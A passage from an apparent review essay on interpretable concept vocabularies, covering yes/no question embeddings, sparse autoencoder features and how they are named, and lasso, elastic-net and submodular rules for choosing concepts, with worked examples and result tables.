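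The question about extreme diets comes from CQG-MBQA's explanation of a medical case, which Tang and colleagues reproduce. It was one of the three top-scoring questions for a text about a lung cancer patient with chest pain. The answer is correct, but it would be equally correct for a restaurant review or a weather report. Asking whether something is present rather than absent avoids most such questions.

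It is harder to judge the usefulness of questions that nearly always get a no. Sun, Huang and colleagues count more no answers as an advantage, because they leave fewer questions to read. But a question that gets a yes for one text in a hundred provides only about 0.08 bits of information per text on average, compared with 1 bit for a question that splits the texts evenly. Oda and colleagues compared equal numbers of general and specific questions. When a yes required at least 70% confidence from the small model, the general questions tended to do better, because most of the specific ones got a no. When a yes required only 30%, there was little difference between the two kinds.

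CQG-MBQA's questions may also be narrower than the clusters they came from. Half of the texts that GPT-4o-mini labeled for each question came from the question's own cluster, but only 12% of the answers were yes. If the clusters were large enough to supply that half, fewer than one in four of their labeled texts got a yes, even if every yes came from inside the cluster. The quality filter can miss this because it uses only five texts from the cluster. A question that fits half of the cluster has a 1 in 32 chance of getting a yes for all five, so some of the roughly 50,000 candidates could pass by chance.

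The model has to answer yes or no even when the text doesn't contain the answer. In an example from Oda and colleagues, the text is the search query "what level is blood pressure too low". The model answered yes to the question about academic settings and yes to whether alarming conditions were absent, though the query is too short to judge either. QA-Emb's question "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" has a similar problem, since the model sees only the last ten words of a story, which may not form a sentence.

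A model can also fail on questions that do have an answer. Benara and colleagues tested models on the 54 classification tasks used by Zhong and colleagues. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance for "Is the input about math research?", because the models also answered yes for most of the non-math texts, which came from fields such as chemistry that also use numbers and notation.

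A 0 can also be ambiguous, as in Ludan and colleagues' system. "Does the patient smoke?" gets a 0 both for a note about a lifelong non-smoker and for one that never mentions smoking. Without an "N/A" option like ClinStructor's, a researcher needs a second question to tell these apart, such as "Does the note state that the patient does not smoke?"

A yes/no answer also doesn't record how strongly a concept applies. "The soup was a little cold" and "the worst meal of my life" both get a yes to "Does the reviewer complain about the food?", though they probably go with different star ratings. One response is to use the model's probability of yes as the score, as Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues did with adjectives. Benara and colleagues tried this with a small model trained to imitate the answers, and the average correlation with brain activity rose only from 0.111 to 0.113. But the probability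 measures how sure the model is, not how strong the complaint is. The soup remark is mild but plainly a complaint, so it could score as high as the remark about the worst meal. A stricter question, such as "Does the reviewer say the food was inedible?", would separate the two reviews, though every text that gets a yes to it would also get a yes to the first.

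## Finding concepts in text embeddings and naming them afterwards

A question can enter a vocabulary only if a person or a language model thinks of asking it. Researchers who start from the data argue that neither will think of every property that matters. The CEBaB aspects, for example, leave out originality. These researchers first look for patterns in the texts, then keep the ones relevant to the research question, and name them last. The concepts they find may be ordinary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a researcher can know all about surprise without knowing that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

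Patterns found in the texts are also certain to occur in them, whereas a generated list can include concepts that do not. Sun and colleagues' list for AG News included 5G, which did not exist when the stories were published. No pattern in those stories could have been about 5G, although a language model might still have mislabeled one as 5G.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that turns a vector into another set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original vector from them. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, apply one to text embeddings, with one vector e of 1,536 numbers for each text. Their network computes M activations, z, and a reconstruction, ê:

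z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

The network learns the W's and b's by minimizing the squared error ‖e − ê‖². W_enc produces one raw activation for each of the M features. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to 0, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to 0. Each column of W_dec is a *direction*, a list of 1,536 numbers for one feature. The reconstruction ê is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation, plus a constant vector.

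Suppose M is 6, k is 2, and a review's raw activations are 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, −0.2, 0.3 and 0. TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.7, so the reconstruction is b_dec + 0.9 × (direction 1) + 0.7 × (direction 3). If feature 1 is active on reviews that describe slow service and feature 3 on reviews of sushi, the network represents this review as mostly slow service and some sushi. Other designs replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the activations, λ‖z‖₁, which also pushes most activations to 0.

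The error formula doesn't measure readability, but readable features tend to appear because a large collection covers many concepts while any one text contains only a few. When the network can use only 32 features per review, its error is lowest if each feature stands for something that recurs as a unit. A feature that mixed food poisoning with live music would push the reconstruction of every jazz bar review towards food poisoning, and the network would have to use one of its other 31 features to correct that. Without the limit, the network could make such corrections freely, so a single number can track several unrelated things, as the numbers inside ordinary language models usually do. This is an empirical tendency, and some features are still unreadable.

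The designer has to choose M, the number of features available for the whole collection, and k, the number available for each text. Movva and colleagues illustrate the choice with imagined restaurant reviews. With M = 16 and k = 4, one feature might cover all mentions of price. Raising M to 32 might split it into one feature for high prices and one for low prices, and also raising k to 8 might add a feature as minor as the number of exclamation marks. Larger values give finer concepts but also more redundant and uninterpretable ones.

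For 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, they used M = 1,024 and k = 32, so the average feature is active on at most 6,250 reviews. They picked these values by checking how well a few selected features predicted the ratings of separate validation reviews. The autoencoder is not trained on the ratings, but the ratings affect the choice of M and k, and so how finely it divides the reviews.

### From features to named concepts

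Movva and colleagues call their method HypotheSAEs. After training the autoencoder, they select features with a lasso regression, which predicts the label y from the matrix Z of all activations:

minimize (1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

N is the number of texts and β holds one weight per feature. The λ term adds a penalty proportional to the size of each weight, so the regression sets most weights to exactly 0. The system adjusts λ until the number of remaining features matches the number of concepts the researcher wants, which was 20 in the main experiments.

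Only then does a language model get involved. For each selected feature, GPT-4o sees ten texts from the top tenth of the feature's positive activations and ten from the bottom tenth, and names a concept that the first group has and the second lacks. It does this three times with different samples. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether each proposed name applies to 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts, and the system keeps the name that best matches the activations. (A later section takes up the flaws of scores like this one.)

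Using weakly activating texts for the contrast, instead of random ones, affects how specific the names are, as does the range of strongly activating texts shown. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o could name a feature "articles about Napoleon" if it saw only the top tenth of activating texts, even though the feature was active on European leaders in general. Movva and colleagues widened the range until the names were about as specific as Wikipedia's own topics, which they describe as a judgment call.

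The names matter because the final test uses them and ignores the autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini reads held-out texts and answers whether each named concept is present, and a regression predicts the label from those answers. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much a name can lose. Let S be the difference in the average label, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that have a property and texts that don't. Then

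S(name) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the share of texts without the named concept and the share on which the feature is inactive)

Precision is the share of texts containing the named concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. Suppose reviews that activate a feature have an average rating of 0.2 and the rest average 0.7, so the separation S is 0.5. If precision is 0.9, recall is 0.8, and the feature and the concept are each absent from 95% of reviews, δ is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. The named concept must then separate the ratings by at least 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29. The bound is of little use for small effects. Most of the concepts that predicted clicks on news headlines had separations between 0.09 and 0.16, so a loss of 0.21 could eliminate them, and they have to be checked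 with the held-out test.

Better names make more predictive concepts. On Yelp, Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten names for each of 20 features. The best-scoring names together explained 76% of the variance in ratings, and the worst-scoring ones 61%. For one feature, the best name was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", which alone explained 10%. The worst was a generic phrase about management responding to a problem, which explained 0.3%.

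### Results against other methods

Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on three real datasets. One task was to predict which of two headlines got more clicks on Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. The others were to predict Yelp star ratings and the party of speakers in the 2005–2007 US Congress.

The comparison included three other methods, each of which also produced 20 concepts. BERTopic groups similar embeddings into topics, which a language model then labels. NLParam trains a small network to predict the label, has a language model name the network's internal units, and revises the names over several rounds. HypoGeniC shows a language model labeled texts and asks for hypotheses, then asks for new ones based on the texts it got wrong. The numbers in parentheses in the table are how many of the 20 concepts remained statistically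 significant on held-out texts when all 20 were in the same regression. The costs are for the speeches, at January 2025 prices.

| Method | Headlines, AUC | Yelp, share of variance explained | Congress, AUC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.69 (15) | 0.76 (15) | 0.70 (15) | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.62 (1) | 0.65 (12) | 0.64 (10) | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.66 (5) | 0.58 (11) | 0.65 (8) | $69.92 |
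| HypoGeniC | 0.65 (3) | 0.78 (12) | 0.68 (5) | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC have a language model read every training text, so Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000 texts. The limit may have hurt their results on Yelp and Congress, but every method had the full training set on headlines, where the gap in significant concepts was widest. HypoGeniC's narrow win on Yelp came from concepts such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restate the rating.

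The method also found differences between the parties that specialists had missed. An earlier study of Congress had identified 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, and counts of those phrases alone gave an AUC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues asked for 100 concepts, of which 33 were significant, and adding those raised the AUC to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 stayed significant alongside the phrases. The phrase "oil companies", for example, was more common among Democrats, but a reader can't tell from the phrase what they were saying. The matching concept was "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

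Checking the names against activations seems to matter less than one would expect. Without that step, HypotheSAEs cost $0.15 on the speeches and had the same AUC, and 14 of its 20 concepts were significant instead of 15.

In any of these tasks, the label may correlate with a variable the researcher already knows about, such as the cuisine. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* notes that the selection step can use any statistical model, and adapts that step so that a feature must help predict the label beyond what the researcher's own variables explain.

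### Features from inside a language model

An embedding summarizes a whole text in one vector. A language model also builds a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it reads, and an autoencoder can work on those instead. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with 65,536 features that the company Goodfire had trained on the internal vectors of Llama 3.3 70B. A document's score on a feature is the feature's highest activation on any token. Each document therefore gets a row of scores, as it would with a concept vocabulary, but with tens of thousands of named columns.

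Jiang and colleagues used the scores to compare collections of texts. For each feature, they computed the share of documents in each collection that activate it, subtracted one share from the other, and looked at the features with the largest differences. They compared this approach with two versions of a method in which a language model reads pairs of answers to the same prompt, proposes differences, and then summarizes or clusters its proposals. A language model checked every claimed difference on all the answers. The differences found from features were larger on average, and the other methods used 2 to 8 times as many tokens. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models of the time.

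The language models tended to propose broad qualities such as "flawed reasoning", while the features gave narrower ones such as asking a clarifying question. Narrower concepts are easier to check, which may partly explain why they held up better.

The researchers also tested whether they could find concepts that occur together. They hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They ranked pairs of features by how much more often the two occurred together than chance would predict, and discarded pairs with similar names, such as "dog" and "pet", because those are expected to occur together. The planted combinations were among the remaining pairs. A language model that read the same thousand texts found them only sometimes, and its findings changed when the researchers shuffled the texts, even at temperature zero.

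The toolkit's concepts are not guaranteed to occur in the texts, because Goodfire trained the autoencoder on chat conversations. A complaint in a restaurant review has a feature only if something like it also came up in those chats. The economics paper *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats training on outside data as a good way to generate hypotheses. The list of concepts exists before anyone looks at the new data, and the researcher then tests every concept on it.

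Topic models are an older way of finding themes without labels. The classic one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez et al., 2025) keeps the mathematics of such models but counts features instead of words. A document's count for a feature is the number of tokens on which the feature's activation exceeds the 80th percentile of its usual positive values. A topic is a weighted set of feature descriptions. For a Phillis Wheatley poem about being brought from Africa to America, both LDA and the feature version found the religious theme, but only the feature version added topics on the poem's history and on race.

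Across eight datasets, the feature-based models matched or beat word-based and neural topic models on coherence, a measure of how well the parts of a topic fit together. A language model that compared topics in pairs also consistently chose theirs. The experiments left out TopicGPT, in which a language model writes the topics, because it needs too many paid calls. The results therefore support building topics from features rather than words, but don't show whether finding topics in the data works better than having a language model write them.

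### Naming a feature from its direction

All of these methods name a feature by showing a language model texts that activate it. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that the resulting name describes what the texts have in common, which may not be what the feature represents. These methods also require running a large collection of texts through the model again for every new autoencoder. *SAEVerbalizer* names a feature using only its direction, which is its column of the decoder matrix W_dec.

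They give a language model a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, and add the direction to the model's internal vectors at one layer:

h′ = h + α × n × v

Here h is the vector of a token in the prompt, v is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the vectors at that point, and α sets the strength (0.2 by default). The layers above then write the explanation. Meng and colleagues train those layers beforehand on up to 48,000 pairs of directions and descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website of features and their descriptions. They use a language model to keep only the descriptions that fit their example texts well.

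According to a language model judge, the system's explanations of features it had not seen agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3% of the time, up from 1.6% before training. Agreement was 56.1% among features with the best-supported descriptions, and 80.5% among a group of those that the autoencoder's design had trained to do more of the reconstruction. These results are for the best configuration, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model at an early layer. For the smallest model, at a late layer, agreement was about 4% to 7% on most features.

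The system isn't always wrong when its description of a feature differs from Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the system wrote "forever". The texts support the shorter answer because the strongest activation is always on that word. But the system was trained on descriptions that other models wrote from example texts, so it may have learned their errors too, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't test it on autoencoders for text embeddings like those in HypotheSAEs.

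If it works there too, it would make naming thousands of features much cheaper, but the names would still need to be checked against real texts. The savings would also matter less for HypotheSAEs, which names only the 20 features it selects.

### Duplicates, splits and features without a good name

Concepts found in the data can still overlap. Of HypotheSAEs' 15 significant concepts for Yelp, six are about staff or service, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". Two more are about enthusiastic punctuation, one is about food poisoning and another is about food safety. None is about prices, waiting or noise. Movva and colleagues count significant concepts in a joint regression because it should penalize redundancy, but with 10,000 held-out reviews, even heavily overlapping concepts can all be significant.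 HypotheSAEs' lead over the other methods in the number of significant concepts therefore comes partly from concepts that overlap.

Some of this overlap probably comes from the autoencoder dividing one idea among several features. A smaller autoencoder would merge them but could lose the narrower concepts, so for the headlines Movva and colleagues trained autoencoders of two sizes and selected features from both. A related problem is *absorption*, in which a general feature stays inactive on texts that a more specific feature covers. For example, a "complains about staff" feature might be inactive on complaints about bartenders because there is a bartender feature, so its name would describe more texts than it detects.

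Retraining can also change the list of concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reporting that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A researcher who wants to treat the concepts as properties of the reviews should train more than once and check which concepts recur.

The features are also limited by what the embedding captures. A passing remark about parking in a long review may barely affect the embedding, and then no feature can recover it. The autoencoder can also lose information. On the headlines, predictions from all of its features had an AUC 0.08 lower than predictions from the embeddings, and a larger autoencoder didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines. On the speeches, predictions didn't get worse until Movva and colleagues cut the features down to 20. On Yelp, most of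 the loss came from replacing the features' activations with their names.

Some features have no clear name, or get a wrong one. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues had a language model filter out features that looked spurious before building topics, and Jiang and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of the 200 features that mattered most in each comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

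### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders are useful for *probing*, which means training a simple classifier on a language model's internal vectors to detect a property. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five standard methods that used the original vectors.

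For each task, the study used validation data to pick the best method, as a researcher would, once with the autoencoder among the options and once without, and then compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option made the average test result slightly worse. It also did not help when there were few examples or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression on the original vectors, the autoencoder did no better when some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

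Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why an earlier study had found a small advantage for autoencoders. That study used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while they had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest activation on 60 of the tasks, the autoencoder's share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the other methods could also use the whole text, so much of the advantage had come from comparing autoencoders with methods limited to the last token.

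A concept that looks nearly perfect in one language can fail in another. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64 because it does not activate on the French phrase.

These results, along with similar ones from other researchers, led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind to announce that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that the negative results all concern known concepts. A researcher who wants to detect happy tweets can train a classifier directly, and an autoencoder can only lose information. Finding out which concepts predict clicks is a different task, because the concepts are not known in advance. In HypotheSAEs, an unreliable feature does limited harm, since its activations are used only to suggest a concept,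 and a language model then checks new texts for the named concept.

Peng and Movva have a stake in this argument because they also created HypotheSAEs, but there is evidence for it. They report that selecting directly from the embedding dimensions, without an autoencoder, yields fewer significant concepts, and that raters find those concepts less helpful. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree. They found that logistic regression could expose the same faults in datasets as the autoencoder's features did, such as AI-written texts that tend to end in a period where human ones end in a space. But they add that an ordinary classifier finds only the single most relevant pattern, whereas an autoencoder can separate many.

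I think the reply works if a person or a language model uses the concept names to score the texts again. It doesn't help a classifier that uses the activations themselves as concept scores. A French listing that describes a spacious living room would get a 0 on "mentions of living rooms", and a reader who trusted the name would conclude that the listing doesn't mention one.

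## Choosing a small set from many candidates: sparse and submodular selection

Language models and autoencoders can both produce far more concepts than anyone would read. Sun, Huang and colleagues ended up with 9,614 questions, and Movva and colleagues had 1,024 features but wanted only 20 concepts. Choosing from a pool this large requires a rule, and different rules can produce very different vocabularies from the same pool.

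Researchers disagree about how to choose the concepts. Some keep the set that best predicts the label, while others pick a varied set that represents the whole pool. Many recent methods balance these goals, because selecting only for prediction can yield several concepts that express the same idea, and selecting only for variety can include concepts unrelated to the label.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026), which deals with images, chooses concepts purely for variety. Its method takes a sample of images and tries to rebuild each image's vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors. At each step it adds the concept that reduces the error most, and it stops at a preset number of concepts or when the remaining ones are just combinations of those already chosen. The method doesn't use labels, so it works with few or no labeled examples. On restaurant reviews, though, it might choose several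 concepts about cuisine, because cuisine accounts for much of the difference between reviews even if it doesn't affect the rating.

### Lasso and elastic net

Lasso, which Movva and colleagues used to select features, chooses for prediction. It finds the weights β that minimize

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ₁‖β‖₁

X holds the concept scores and y the labels, and λ₁ sets how heavily lasso penalizes the absolute size of the weights.

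When the concepts are uncorrelated and on the same scale, lasso moves every weight towards 0 by λ₁/2, stopping at 0. Suppose the weights without a penalty are 1.2 for food, 0.8 for service, −0.5 for noise and 0.2 for parking. With λ₁ = 0.6, they become 0.9, 0.5, −0.2 and 0, so parking drops out. With λ₁ = 1.2, they become 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0, so noise drops out too. Ridge regression, an older method, penalizes the squares of the weights instead. Here it divides them all by the same number, so it never removes a concept.

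Lasso doesn't determine how to split weight between near-duplicate concepts that have identical scores. Suppose "friendly waiters" and "courteous staff" have the same scores on every review and need a combined weight of 0.8. The predictions and the penalty are the same whether one concept gets 0.8 or each gets 0.4. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that lasso has no unique solution in this situation. Lasso does rule out the misleading split into 1.8 and −1.0, because those absolute values add up to 2.8 rather than 0.8.

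Real scores are rarely identical, so a small difference decides which concept gets more weight. If "friendly waiters" tracks the ratings slightly better in this sample, shifting weight to it reduces the error without raising the penalty, and the weight on "courteous staff" often ends up at 0. A different sample of reviews could have reversed the result. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) calls the choice fairly arbitrary and questions how interpretable it is, since all the correlated variables may be of interest.

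Zou and Hastie's elastic net adds the ridge penalty to lasso's:

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ₁‖β‖₁ + λ₂‖β‖²

The squared term favors equal weights. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4 have squares that add up to 0.32, while 0.8 and 0 give 0.64, so identical concepts now get identical weights. Zou and Hastie prove that when two concepts' weights have the same sign, the weights differ by at most (‖y‖₁/λ₂) × √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the concepts. The square root falls from 0.32 when ρ is 0.95 to 0.04 when ρ is 0.999. This *grouping effect* fits the result in QA-Emb, where elastic net kept two almost identical questions about places with almost equal weights.

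Zou and Hastie designed elastic net with genes in mind. Genes on the same biological pathway often rise and fall together, and a biologist wants to find the whole group. Someone reading a vocabulary usually wants one name per idea, so it helps that lasso tends to drop near-duplicates, as long as the reader knows that the surviving name stands for a group. Otherwise she may conclude that a dropped concept, such as courtesy, doesn't matter. A researcher could publish the dropped near-duplicates beside the concept that replaced them.

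Elastic net can also mislead because, as *Random lasso* (2011) points out, it pulls the weights of highly correlated variables together even when their effects are opposite. For example, popular restaurants tend to have long waits, but popularity may go with higher ratings and waiting with lower ones. The paper also suggests pooling lasso's selections across different samples. If lasso picks different members of a correlated group each time, pooling should recover most of the group, though it takes much more computation. Even without pooling, rerunning lasso on resampled texts would show a researcher which concepts were selected by luck.

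Lasso also cannot select more concepts than there are texts, which matters for small datasets. With 50 reviews and 500 candidates, it can select at most 50 concepts, while elastic net can select any number.

### Scoring a concept by what it adds

Lasso reduces redundancy only as a side effect of prediction. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes it directly, with a rule that adds one concept at a time:

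next concept = the candidate c with the highest I(c; y) − average of I(c; c′) over the concepts c′ already chosen

I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the paper's example, "has red breast" and "has red chest" both help identify a robin, but once one is on the list, the other adds almost no information.

Because this formula averages overlap across the list, the penalty for duplicating a single concept weakens as the list grows. If the list has ten concepts and a candidate duplicates one but is unrelated to the other nine, the penalty is a tenth of its overlap with that one. A strong predictor could therefore be added late even though the list already contains its duplicate.

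Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, avoid this problem by rewarding coverage instead of penalizing overlap. Their system, LaBo, classifies images. For each class, GPT-3 writes 500 sentences, another model splits them into short concepts, and the system removes any class names. It then picks a fixed number of concepts per class, 50 by default, to maximize

F(C) = α × Σ D(c) + β × Σ max φ(s, c)

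C is the chosen set. The first sum adds up the discriminativeness D(c) of each chosen concept. The second adds up the similarity φ between each candidate s in the pool and its closest chosen concept, so it measures how well C covers the pool. The constants α and β weight the two sums.

To compute D(c), LaBo takes the concept's average similarity to the images of each class and converts these averages into shares that add up to 1. D(c) is the sum of p × log p over the classes, where p is the share for each class. Its maximum is 0, when one class has the whole share. If the score were applied to reviews, a concept with shares of 0.75 for one-star reviews and 0.25 for five-star reviews would score −0.56, and one with equal shares would score −0.69.

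### A worked selection

Suppose a researcher wants to choose two concepts from a pool of four. Their discriminativeness scores, here on a simpler scale from 0 to 1, are 0.9 for "food quality", 0.85 for "tasty dishes", 0.6 for "slow service" and 0.3 for "loud room". The similarity between "food quality" and "tasty dishes" is 0.95, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. Both weights, α and β, are 1.

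Ranking by score picks "food quality" and "tasty dishes", whose scores add up to 1.75. They cover themselves fully (1 + 1) and the other two candidates barely (0.1 + 0.1), so coverage is 2.2 and the total is 3.95.

A *greedy algorithm* instead adds whichever concept raises the total most, then recalculates the gains and repeats. The table shows the gains at each step.

| Candidate | Gain as the first concept | Gain after "food quality" |
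|---|---|---|
| Food quality | 3.05 | – |
| Tasty dishes | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Slow service | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| Loud room | 1.60 | 1.20 |

"Tasty dishes" is nearly the best first choice, but its gain falls from 3.00 to 0.90 once "food quality" is on the list, because it now adds only 0.05 of coverage. The algorithm picks "slow service" second instead, for a total of 4.55, the highest of any pair.

The two food concepts would be selected if discriminativeness were weighted more than 3.4 times as heavily as coverage. Yang and colleagues tune these weights on validation data, so the variety in the list depends on which weights give the best accuracy.

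### What the greedy guarantee promises

F has diminishing returns, a property called *submodularity*. Adding a concept to a list never increases F by more than adding it to a shorter list contained in the first. This property matters because checking every possible list is infeasible. There are more than 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 50 concepts from 500, while the greedy algorithm needs fewer than 25,000 calculations of F.

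Yang and colleagues state that greedy selection comes within a constant factor of the best possible score. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score. Their result assumes that the function is submodular and *monotone* (adding a concept never lowers the score), that the empty list scores 0, and that the only restriction is the number of concepts, k.

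Because the function is monotone, adding all the concepts from the best possible list to the current one gives a score at least as high as the best list's. Diminishing returns then imply that at least one of those concepts, added alone, closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current score and the best. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best score, a fraction that is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

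LaBo's function doesn't quite meet these conditions. D(c) is never above 0, so adding a concept that separates the classes poorly and covers little can lower the total. Adding the same constant to every D(c), large enough to make them all positive, fixes this. The best list stays the same because all lists have the same length, but the 63% guarantee then applies to the adjusted score.

The guarantee is also weak, at 75% of the best score for two concepts. In the worked example, "food quality" and "tasty dishes" reach 87% (3.95 out of 4.55), so a list with an obvious duplicate would satisfy it. It also applies only to F, not to whether the classifier is accurate or whether people understand the concepts.

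### Which rule gives the most accurate classifier

Yang and colleagues compared their rule with four others on 11 image datasets. The similarity rule picks the concepts most similar to a class's images, even if those concepts also resemble other classes. The table gives average accuracy in percent for different amounts of training data.

| Selection rule | 1 image per class | 16 images per class | All images |
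|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.24 | 78.29 | 85.06 |
| Similarity to the class | 54.59 | 77.32 | 84.88 |
| Coverage only | 59.73 | 78.90 | 85.60 |
| Discriminativeness only | 60.99 | 77.90 | 85.31 |
| Both (LaBo) | 63.03 | 79.10 | 85.71 |

The balanced rule was best throughout, but its lead over random choice shrank from 3.8 points with one image per class to less than 0.7 with all the images. With that much data, the prediction layer can find usable weights for almost any 50 concepts per class. Selection also seems to matter more for short lists, which are the ones a person can read. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* ranks concepts by how strongly they respond to the class names, and this ranking beat random choice by 27.7 points with 50 concepts and 23.8 with 100, but by only 4.6 with 500 and 2.9 with 1,000.

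On average, the concepts LaBo's rule selects describe their top-scoring images less often than randomly selected concepts do, a problem that accuracy doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues showed people the ten images that scored highest on a concept and asked which ones the concept described. Averaged over the 11 datasets, people said the concept described 14.1% of the images when LaBo had selected the concepts and 22.5% when the selection was random. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rule favors specific, varied concepts, which are harder for the image model to recognize. But the rule improved agreement on ImageNet, the largest dataset.

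A newer comparison favors lasso. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, replace the single bottleneck with a decision tree that uses a different short list of concepts at each branching point. To recognize a cat, the model might first separate animals from vehicles and then cats from other animals. They tested five ways of choosing those lists, again only on images, using ten kinds of everyday object (CIFAR-10), 101 human actions (UCF101) and the 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used. The orthogonality rule selects concepts whose embeddings differ as much as possible from each other.

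| Selection rule | Objects | Actions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 92.26 | 85.44 | 65.79 |
| Submodular | 87.18 | 83.29 | 59.71 |
| Similarity | 83.79 | 80.85 | 52.08 |
| Random | 81.25 | 81.79 | 57.54 |
| Orthogonality | 79.31 | 77.51 | 61.63 |

Lasso beat submodular selection by 5.1 points on objects, 2.2 on actions and 6.1 on birds. Choosing for variety alone did worse than choosing at random on two of the three datasets. Wang and Paschke give no error bars for these results. In their main experiments, their full model's accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.51 points over three runs, so lasso's lead is probably not noise.

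The test favors lasso, however. Before applying any selection rule, Wang and Paschke removed concepts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9, which left less redundancy for a coverage term to reduce. Lasso also selects concepts by fitting a classifier to the same kind of scores that the final model uses. Wang and Paschke judged the rules by accuracy and didn't ask people about the lists. Accuracy is an especially poor guide here, since an ordinary bottleneck whose concepts were 60 random dictionary phrases reached 89.2% on the objects in the same study. The results support lasso for prediction but don't show that its lists explain more.

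### Merging concepts that respond to the same inputs

LaBo selects concepts separately for each class, so it can select "four legs" twice, once for deer and once for horses. The list also grows with the number of classes. At 50 concepts per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes need 50,000 concepts.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, merge concepts that respond to the same images, even if their wording differs. They first score every concept on the images and drop those that match their own class poorly. They then compute the cosine similarity between the score columns of each remaining pair, and treat two concepts as near-duplicates if it exceeds a threshold. The algorithm keeps the concept with the most near-duplicates, deletes those near-duplicates and repeats until every concept has been kept or deleted. Each kept concept is assigned to every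 class that it or its deleted near-duplicates came from. The method then limits each class to a few concepts that it shares with no other class.

The same idea would work with yes/no answers about texts. Suppose "friendly waiters" gets a yes for 180 reviews, "courteous staff" for 200, and both for 170. The cosine similarity is 170/√(180 × 200), or about 0.90, so a threshold of 0.85 would merge them.

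Zhao and colleagues use thresholds from 0.9996 to 0.9999, which seem extremely strict. The thresholds are probably this high because the scores come from an image model whose similarities are all positive and close together. For example, if one concept scores 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 on three images and another scores 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20, they rank the images in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.989. Subtracting each concept's average score first would give −1 and make the threshold much easier to interpret.

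Over 11 image datasets, their method used 545 concepts on average and was 78.3% accurate, compared with 7,900 concepts and 72.8% for LaBo. The improvement can't all be attributed to merging, because they also used a newer language model that was given example images when it wrote the concepts. In a test within their own system, sharing some concepts between classes worked better than either separate lists for each class or one list shared by all. Accuracy rose sharply when each class could keep one concept of its own and leveled off after two.

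They also propose a measure that combines accuracy with list length:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^0.25

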